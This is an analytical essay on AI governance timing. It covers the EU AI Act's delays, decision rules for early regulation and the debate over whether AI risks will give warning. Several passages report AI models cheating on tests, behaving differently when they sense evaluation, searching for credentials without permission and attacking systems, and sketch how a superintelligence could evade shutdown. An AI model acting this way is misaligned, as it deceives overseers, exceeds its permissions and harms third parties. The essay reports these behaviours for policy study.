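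Still, nobody could have predicted these incidents from Sydney. Sydney had no task to pursue and no means of breaking into anything, and it alarmed people mostly by its tone. Anthropic's own recent models had shown much closer precursors. Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials without permission, and Fable 5 had justified and engaged in price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. For this reason, Anthropic regards the incidents as a more severe form of known faults, not as a new kind of misalignment. Even so, its pre-release tests had given no warning of anything this severe. It has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

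A single good result can mislead too. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured when the research model, the newest of the three it had looked at, stopped attacking on its own once it had identified its target as real. When the company replayed that moment, the model kept attacking most of the time.

### Faults that faded

These three histories are selected examples in which the fault came back, and many other early faults did not. GPT-2's successors soon stopped writing about fires under water. The image generators of 2022 were notorious for drawing hands with too many fingers, which is now rare. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the strangers who talked to it, and within a day they had it posting racist messages. Developers mostly avoided this in later chatbots by not letting them learn directly from live conversations, though it would have been reasonable in 2016 to predict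 that the public would corrupt every later chatbot in the same way.

The extra fingers and underwater fires came from a lack of ability, so they went away as systems became more capable. Tay's fault came from a design choice that others could avoid. Reward hacking is harder to eliminate because developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, and a more capable model can find more ways to exploit the gap between the measure and the goal. People's readiness to confide in machines doesn't depend on the machines' ability. The cause of an early fault is therefore a better predictor of later faults than its severity.

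Even reward hacking may be declining at some companies. In December 2026, the safety firm Gray Swan published tests in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic also reports progress on the faults behind its incidents. In a simulation modelled on those incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

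But a model may also cheat less because it can tell that someone is testing it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a new benchmark, a third of the rate of the next best model. On one task where it did cheat, the rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without that sentence, at 34% compared with 57%, which suggests that some of the improvement doesn't depend on being told about the test.

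In 2025, METR warned that if developers simply punished the cheating they could see, models might learn to cheat in ways that were harder to spot. In 2026 it added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. A sceptic could fairly object that no result would ever reassure METR. METR can answer this objection by saying in advance which results would. It would be reassuring if a model behaved the same whether or not it thought it was being tested, or if cheating fell after developers fixed the flaws in their scoring instead of punishing the models that exploited them.

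### What a weak system cannot show

Some dangers don't appear in early systems, because a system needs a certain level of ability to show them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model would mislead its testers in 20% of the cases where it noticed an advantage in doing so, but that it never notices one. A thousand tests will find no deception, just as they would with an honest model. If its successor has the same tendency but notices an advantage half the time, the same tests should find about a hundred cases.

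*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) argues that the danger comes from combining high capability with "Property X", a cluster of traits that includes acting as an agent, planning far ahead and strategic awareness, which is an understanding of power and of how to influence events. Matteucci and colleagues rated DeepMind's Gato as high in Property X, although it was not a very capable system. They thought most AI systems of the time were low in Property X and so could do only limited harm, but that this might change rapidly unless someone steered research elsewhere.

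Their ratings were personal judgements, and they admitted that nobody could yet measure Property X. Their description of ChatGPT can still be compared with what is known about frontier models now.

| Trait | ChatGPT, as Matteucci and colleagues saw it in 2023 | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | None | In Anthropic's four incidents, models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch |
| Strategic planning | None | Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, most of them in pursuit of one plan, and found ways around obstacles |
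| Strategic awareness | Some potential, through modelling its users | Awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts |

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the figure in the last row, which originally comes from Anthropic. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three slightly earlier models. This row is the weakest of the three because recognising a test is only a small part of strategic awareness.

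The description "no agency, no strategic planning" was out of date for the best general-purpose models within about three years, though it still fits specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They were trying to get past a hacking test.

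The most serious danger that Matteucci and colleagues had in mind was a system that seeks power, and Anthropic's incidents are not an example of it. The company found that the models had no goals beyond the assigned task, did not coordinate with each other and did not try to hide what they had done. This is better evidence against power-seeking than the same finding would have been in 2023, because these models could at least have carried out a long plan of their own. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that year, outside testers checked whether it could copy itself and gather resources, and found that it was not effective at this. They were right about GPT-4, but because it lacked the skill, their result was not evidence of what a more skilful model would try.

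## Why plan governance before highly capable systems exist?

The usual argument for planning early is that once stronger AI systems exist, it may be much harder to act on the evidence they provide. A government might prefer to wait because that evidence would be better, since weak systems cannot reveal every danger.

### The control dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the effects to justify it. Once the effects are plain, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

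Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

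AI systems can become entrenched much faster than cars did. Users protested at losing GPT-4o little more than a year after its release. And once a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

Collingridge's advice for handling the dilemma was to make "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would solve it. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. But Croy thinks complete ignorance is rare. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of the car in 1908, because people had decades of experience with a similar technology. Early AI systems can help planners in the same way, to the extent that later ones resemble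 them.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a related problem called the evidence dilemma. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. An earlier edition, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned that if capabilities leapt suddenly, waiting could "even make mitigation impossible".

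Collingridge worried mainly that society would come to depend on a technology before discovering its faults. The evidence dilemma also concerns speed, since an AI system could do serious harm before many people depend on it.

The safety report itself shows how evidence lags. It came out in February 2026 and covered research published before December 2025. Two months after its release, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already conceded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report could not keep up, and had begun publishing updates between editions.

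### How long the EU AI Act has taken

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented example of how long it takes to write rules for AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, eleven months after OpenAI released GPT-3. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament added that chapter during negotiations. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, sets out the timetable.

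| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text, which enters into force on August 1 | 39 |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply, for example on social scoring | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement starts | 63 |
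| December 2027 | Duties for standalone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply (originally August 2027) | 87 |

High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards that companies could use to comply. The standards bodies missed the deadline of April 2025, and then an extended one in August. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and gave the missing standards as one reason. The first standard came out in October 2026, and the rest are still unfinished. Rules that depended less on new standards kept closer to schedule. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty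 to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026.

This history supports both sides. The EU needed more than four years to get from a proposal to duties for general-purpose models, which suggests starting early. But the EU did start early, and its first draft left out these models, which became the most important kind of AI. GPT-3 was already available when the Commission published that draft, so the omission is an argument for paying more attention to early systems. Still, rules based on GPT-3 in 2021 might not have suited later models.

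If a rule takes 36 months to write and pass, and the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every seven months (slightly slower than METR's long-run estimate), that length will double about 5.1 times before the rule passes. The rule would then apply to systems that can handle tasks about 35 times as long as those AI could do when drafting began. The increase was larger for the AI Act. METR's estimates of task length rose 800-fold between GPT-3 and o3, which came out before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied.

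A fixed list of tests written for the earlier systems would probably be out of date for a model that can do tasks 35 times as long, even if that model is not necessarily 35 times as dangerous.

### A rule for deciding whether to wait

Whether it is worth acting before the evidence is in depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that a dangerous capability arrives, and q the chance that a government that waits will still have time to deal with it. Let L be the loss that early action would avoid, and C the extra cost of acting early. Waiting leads to the loss only if the capability arrives and there is no time left, so the expected loss from waiting is p(1 − q)L. Acting early pays when

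p(1 − q)L > C

In an invented example, there is a 20% chance of AI that could do €100 billion of avoidable damage, and a 70% chance that waiting would leave enough time to prevent it. Early rules would cost an extra €2 billion. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 0.3 × €100 billion, or €6 billion, so acting early is worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if the chance that waiting leaves enough time were above 90%.

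| Invented case | p | q | L (€ billion) | C (€ billion) | p(1 − q)L (€ billion) | Act early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 70% | 100 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Waiting is safer | 20% | 95% | 100 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Early rules are costlier | 20% | 70% | 100 | 10 | 6 | No |
| Waiting is safer, but the early step is cheap | 20% | 95% | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | Yes |
| The danger is remote but enormous | 0.1% | 70% | 100,000 | 2 | 30 | Yes |

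L includes only the harm that early action would prevent. If the rules would prevent only half the harm, L is half as large, and if they would make matters worse, L is negative. C includes the damage done by mistaken rules that stay in force because nobody repeals them. People who disagree about early governance mostly disagree about one or two of these quantities, though some deny that anyone can estimate them.

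### The demand for evidence first

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should hold risks to "a high evidentiary standard" before adopting "highly committal" policies. They wanted researchers to classify the ways AI could do harm and to measure its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the harm people could already do. They also wanted possible policies classified, and a blueprint for when to use each. In terms of the decision rule, they doubted that anyone knew p and L well enough to justify a large C. The same year, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier-model safety bill, partly because he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

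In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Some harms are also hard to study in a laboratory. A good record can mislead too, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

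Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy later made similar arguments. The 2024 article did not list the links that five of its seventeen authors had to for-profit companies, and it now carries a note that some affiliations are missing.

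The comparison with tobacco shows that people can misuse demands for evidence, but it doesn't show that demanding evidence about AI is unreasonable. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to cancer, whereas the evidence for the most serious risks from future AI still comes mostly from modelling, laboratory experiments and theory, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. Likewise, an undisclosed interest is a good reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

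The more useful part of the reply distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to keep records. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

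They list fifteen such measures, including registers of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. Bommasani and co-authors had also called for a registry and incident reporting, but didn't say what role regulators should play. So the two groups disagree less than it seems, and mainly about whether governments should compel companies to supply the evidence.

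### Large harms and modest evidence

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. Anyone who wants to dismiss existential risk from AI therefore has to be extremely sure, and the burden of proof falls mostly on them.

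This argument relies on a very large L, as in the last row of the table of invented cases. That row also shows why some people distrust the argument. Even at a probability of 0.1%, a large enough loss outweighs any ordinary cost, so anyone who imagined a terrible enough outcome could justify almost any rule. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general and says we have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. But he thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because leading researchers think the chance of disaster is far from tiny.

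That answer is only as reliable as the researchers' estimates, and the persuasion tournament suggests that we can't decide whose estimates to trust by looking at who has predicted AI benchmark results well. Price replies to such doubts that doing nothing is also a choice, and that people often have to choose using rough and contested probabilities.

His principle sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, but taking it seriously may only mean paying for research or listening to a warning. Supporters of a particular law still have to show that it would reduce the risk without creating another large one, for example by putting all advanced AI in the hands of one government.

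### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known case for expecting enough time. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They use the phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They reject the view that AI is akin to a separate species that could slip out of human control.

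*AI as Normal Technology* begins with the difference between inventing a technology and using it. New methods and capabilities come first, then products, then early adoption, and finally adaptation, when organisations change how they work. For a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated the first stage with language models and the second with AI code editors. Fast progress at one stage doesn't guarantee it at the next. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took decades.

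Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is spreading slowly too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when hospitals tried it. Customers, regulators and courts give organisations reasons not to hand important decisions to unreliable software. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to stay in charge and to spend more and more of their work supervising AI.

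They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, which is society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Governments would fund research, gather information about how people use AI and how it fails, and strengthen defences such as computer security. They oppose nonproliferation, which would restrict advanced AI to a few trusted developers, because it would be hard to enforce as knowledge spreads. It would also concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those developers failed. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures designed for superintelligence will make things worse.

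Narayanan and Kapoor therefore dispute almost every term in the decision rule. They think that q is high because diffusion is slow, and that drastic rules have a large C and perhaps a negative L. They also object to using p at all, writing in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of AGI risk "is not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate it.

Their position had not changed much by 2026. They are expanding the essay into a book. In January, *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026), Authors Alliance's notice for a public conversation with Kapoor, still compared AI to electricity and the internet. Both men also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people had adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. At least 700 million people were using leading systems every week, but adoption probably remained below 10%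 in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Critics dispute that AI will be a normal technology just because it spreads slowly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks the slow-diffusion view is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But effects that are gradual at first could still change human life more than any earlier technology did.

More important for governance, some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. A criminal can use a model to break into a network without waiting for companies to reorganise. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research straight away, and METR thinks this is already speeding up progress at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders have the same tools, and curl's developers have indeed fixed hundreds of bugs with AI's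 help. But hospitals and town councils are also slow to adopt new defences.

Slow diffusion is thus a good reason to expect enough time to deal with harms that require widespread use, such as mass unemployment. It is a much weaker reason for harms that one attacker or developer could cause, and it doesn't help with harms that AI already causes. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against deepfakes or misinformation.

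### What early rules can cost

SB 1047 shows how a rule can have the wrong target. It would have applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1, which was much better at reasoning, largely because of further training with reinforcement learning and more computing power during use. A threshold based on initial training does not capture such gains well. Newsom vetoed the bill seventeen days later. Dean Ball, who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *How I Approach AI Policy* that the bill's thresholds were out of date before the veto.

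Ball urges caution because he sees regulation as path dependent, meaning early choices constrain later ones. A law locks in what particular people assumed at a particular time, and he expects such assumptions to be wrong even more often in AI. He mainly disputes C, and wants more confidence in p before a government accepts a high cost. He opposed SB 1047 because models could not yet reason well enough to worry him, but promised to reconsider if that changed. He changed his mind after o1 was released, and a year later he supported SB 53, the bill's successor.

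His change of mind shows how quickly a reason for waiting can stop applying. One of his readers objected that doing nothing also constrains later choices. By the time the right policy is clear, AI may have become such a bitter political issue that no sensible law can pass.

Casper and colleagues defend computing power thresholds for some purposes. They argue that until governments can evaluate models well themselves, there may be no better way to decide which ones to look at. A badly chosen threshold causes some unnecessary paperwork if crossing it only means having to register a model, but it would do much more damage in a law that banned every model above it.

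Early rules can also favour companies that are already large. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the Commission estimates that complying with the AI Act adds between €23,850 and €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. The higher figure would be about 8% of a year's revenue for a start-up that earns €500,000, but negligible for Google. Casper and colleagues answer critics who call their fifteen measures burdensome by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most demanding ones. This suggests that those three companies can manage the burden, but not that a new competitor could. Applying the rules only to frontier models would help, since few small firms can afford to train one.

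The EU has tried to reduce the burden through the Digital Omnibus, which simplifies some duties for smaller organisations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding and that the EU has only delayed the problem.

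### Preparing without imposing limits

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) write that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". This is easier to believe about some kinds of preparation than others. It costs a government relatively little to measure what models can do, hire people who understand them and require companies to report serious incidents, and most of that work is useful even if AI progress stops. Licensing developers or capping the size of models, by contrast, may delay useful products and keep out competitors.

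The cheap measures can pass the decision rule even for someone who thinks there is plenty of time (see the fourth row of the table of invented cases). This helps explain why people who otherwise disagree support them. Narayanan and Kapoor want more information about AI's failures, and Ball favours what critics of the Action Plan called "no regrets" policies, meaning ones that make sense however AI develops.

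Such preparation also makes waiting safer. Suppose trained staff and working tests cut the time needed for a binding rule from 36 months to 12. At one doubling every seven months, systems would have advanced about threefold by the time the rule was ready, instead of 35-fold. The AI Act offers a modest example. Because it already had a list of banned practices, lawmakers could use the Digital Omnibus to add apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, that ban takes effect in December 2026, about half a year after lawmakers adopted it. But banning one kind of product is much simpler than writing a standard for testing frontier models.

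Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also propose binding rules that take effect only when AI reaches a stated capability, and that relax if progress slows. Companies would avoid most of the cost until the rules took effect. However, someone has to choose the right trigger and notice when a model reaches it. Models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a government could fail to notice.

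Governments need legal powers as well as staff and tests. If evaluators found that a model could help someone start a pandemic, they could only publish a warning unless the law let them stop its release. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues therefore want governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development. Ball would wait for stronger evidence before accepting such burdensome measures, but waiting is reasonable only if the evidence comes early enough to act on.

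## Will there be a clear warning in time to act?

People who want to wait for stronger evidence usually assume that they will recognise it when it arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that they won't, because there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. He expected plenty of signs that it was coming, but never one that everyone would notice, know others had noticed, and feel able to act on without fear of looking foolish.

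### The smoke-filled room

The comparison comes from an experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley (1968), *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If each student had decided independently, with a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Students who sat with actors told to ignore the smoke were the least likely to report it. Only one in ten did, and the other nine stayed for the full six minutes (paper quoted in Weird Universe, *The Smoke-Filled Room*).

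Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to seem calm and takes everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. He thought people leave when a fire alarm rings because it makes leaving socially acceptable, even though smoke coming under a door is better evidence of fire, since most alarms are false. He suspected that much of the uncertainty people profess about AI is this kind of embarrassment. As a test, he proposed imagining that everyone on Earth gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed on what to do about it. If someone would then feel comfortable doing it, he argued, uncertainty about the date was not what had made them hesitate.

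People often do act when others are present. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings from three places, in which somebody stepped in during about 90% of public conflicts, most often when there were many bystanders. But a fight is hard to mistake for anything else. Most evidence about AI is ambiguous, like the smoke that a student could decide was steam.

### Yudkowsky's case against waiting

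Yudkowsky gave five reasons for not waiting. He opened with an example from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers learned that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Even if there were nothing useful to do yet, a serious planner would have a schedule of what should begin when. Yudkowsky had seen no such schedule from people who wanted to wait on AI, and concluded that they were procrastinating. The comparison assumes that the aliens are definitely coming, and many critics doubt that AGI is, but it is fair to ask for a schedule whatever the odds.

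Yudkowsky drew his second reason from history. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky argued that we learn very little from such predictions, because a technology feels equally distant to its inventors until they are very close to it. He did not claim that the predictions are always wrong, since people also said "fifty years" when it was true.

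The story about Fermi can also be read as showing that his own estimate would have given a planner enough reason to prepare. As the physicist Leo Szilard later told it, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and explained that he meant 10%. Isidor Rabi, another physicist, replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it.

Yudkowsky also argued that most experts judge the timing of a breakthrough by what they know themselves, although it depends on the people who know most. When Fermi's reactor was already running in a squash court at the University of Chicago, an average physicist would still have guessed that nuclear reactors were decades away. Events at Anthropic in 2026 support this argument, since the speed-up that METR found in the company's internal data was hard to see in its public models.

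Researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels, and Yudkowsky thought this would mislead them because their tools keep improving. He asked on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had once barely managed with neural networks, and the most common answer was five. But people at the frontier move on to new hard problems, so their work keeps feeling hard.

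Finally, he doubted that most experts who called AGI distant based their forecasts on any model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. They named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%. Within months a system scored about 70%, and in 2019 language models reached about 90%, so the Winograd forecast seems to have held for its two years but not much longer.

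His other evidence was a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave even odds within 44 years. Others were asked about every *occupation*, and their forecast gave even odds within 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were giving whatever answer sounded respectable. One of his readers offered a less damning explanation. Before the second group forecast a date for all occupations, they had given dates for four particular jobs and for another that they expected machines to take over especially late. To be consistent, they then had to choose a still later date for all occupations. Even so, forecasts that differ by 77 years depending on how the question is asked are a poor basis for deciding that there is plenty of time.

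### Do people need an alarm?

The survey's lead author, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, later replied to the essay. Grace (2021) agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious than they should be, but denied that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in groups stayed seated while an alarm rang. In another film, people heard an alarm and waited for someone to tell them what to do. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store in England killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving.

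Grace thinks people usually escape danger without an alarm, by looking into it and talking to each other. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, someone else gets up to look, and concern grows or fades as they compare what they have found. She points out that concern about climate change, the ozone layer, genetic engineering and Covid grew without any single decisive signal. On this view, people can correct for the group's bias towards calm and try to reduce it, so they don't have to choose between acting before they are convinced and waiting for an alarm that will never ring.

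Grace's examples show that people can act on disputed evidence, but some of them took a long time. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants and spray-can gases could destroy ozone, and governments signed the treaty to phase them out thirteen years later, in 1987. Genetic engineering went faster: scientists called for a halt to some experiments in 1974, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. But few laboratories could do that work, and many of them depended on public money. AI developers are rival companies with a lot of revenue at stake, so the ozone case may be the better guide to timing. Grace admits that the usual process does not look obviously up to the challenge.

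She also points out that fire alarms exist because somebody built them. A person who writes a rule for others to follow, long before any fire, does not look frightened. So a society that lacks an alarm for AI could decide in advance what will count as one.

### ChatGPT and 2026

Yudkowsky listed the things sceptical researchers said would convince them, and one was an AI that seemed smart in conversation. He thought such an AI would already be AGI. ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation to many people in late 2022, but most experts did not conclude that AGI had arrived.

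ChatGPT made it more respectable to worry about AI. In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and two months later Geoffrey Hinton said he was leaving Google so he could speak freely about the risks. But no frontier lab joined the pause, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

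The signs in 2026 were much stronger. Models solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics and broke into real companies' systems during tests. That November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain" and that developers needed to slow down. The midterm elections that month were partly about AI, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

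None of this produced agreement that AGI was close. The voters were also angry about data centres and Silicon Valley's influence on policy. Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because the benefits are so large.

So far, Yudkowsky has been right that no single event would settle the matter, but he seems to have been too pessimistic about what people would do without one. He expected everyone to remain about equally uncertain until very near the end. Instead, some forecasters changed their predicted dates sharply within a few months, and companies and politicians began to act while others still disagreed, which is closer to what Grace described. Yudkowsky could answer that 2026 may already be very near the end, and that he had allowed that the signs might become blatant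 by then.

### Stopping it later

Some critics of existential risk think a warning matters less because people will have many chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. They reconstruct it from interviews and opinion pieces, roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI, meaning one that greatly exceeds people in virtually every kind of thinking, could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
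2. People would have to build it, give up control of the energy and chips it needs, automate the whole economy, let it get hold of weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

Some people conclude that humans can prevent an AI disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt suggested that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried.

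Swoboda and colleagues reply that any checkpoint after a superintelligence exists is unreliable. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack its way to weapons and store copies of itself in many places. It could also make power grids and banks so dependent on it that switching it off would cause chaos. Much of this follows from the definition, since an AI that is far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking will get past obstacles that depend on people being better at these skills. The reply is less convincing about the systems that would come before superintelligence, and most opportunities to intervene would arise while those systems were in use.

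They find the first checkpoint, which is to not build the AI, more promising. But it works only if people can tell that they are about to build something dangerous, and if everyone able to build it agrees not to. New abilities can be hard to predict, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues doubted that labs that would not pause in 2023 would behave responsibly when the stakes were higher. OpenAI and Anthropic have since interrupted some of their own work, which is some evidence against that view, but each did so alone and only for weeks.

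People can also be slow to act when they have the chance. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July lasted six days, so even Schmidt's simple plan of noticing a problem and switching the system off can take longer than it sounds.

### If AGI is not an event

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky that no one will be able to point to the moment when AGI arrives, but they draw almost the opposite conclusion. In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which left no doubt that it had worked and had an immediate effect on the world. AGI has neither property. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, some commentators called it AGI and others saw a marginal improvement.

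They argue that a company announcing it has built AGI is "not an actionable event" for businesses or policymakers. The economic effects will take decades to spread. The dangers depend on an AI's power to change the world around it, and people decide how much of that power to give it. They see no level of capability beyond which people can no longer stay in control.

The distinction between capability and power is sound, but people do not always control how much power they give AI systems. The models in Anthropic's incidents had internet access because of a configuration mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this is a reason to configure systems better, which is the kind of safety work they recommend.

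They make one exception, for recursive self-improvement. They think AI is unlikely to improve itself at an ever faster rate, but they admit they could be wrong and say early warning systems for it are important. This exception matters more in 2026 than when they wrote it, because recursive self-improvement is close to the threshold Anthropic now says it has met.

### Canaries

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because the birds reacted to bad air before the miners did. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a three-step method for finding similar early signs of major changes in AI.

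First, researchers ask experts what still stands in the way of a future event. They ask each expert only about what they know well, such as the limits of a method they use every day, and turn each limitation into a milestone. Next, the experts draw a map with an arrow from milestone A to milestone B wherever progress on A would make progress on B possible. Finally, they look for the canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that block the only route to something important.

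Voter manipulation is one of their examples. People who run online influence campaigns might report that targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. In that case, better language skills in bots would be a milestone, and linguists and AI researchers could work out which skills come first. Before the bots are widely used, governments could watch for those skills and ask the public what it wants done.

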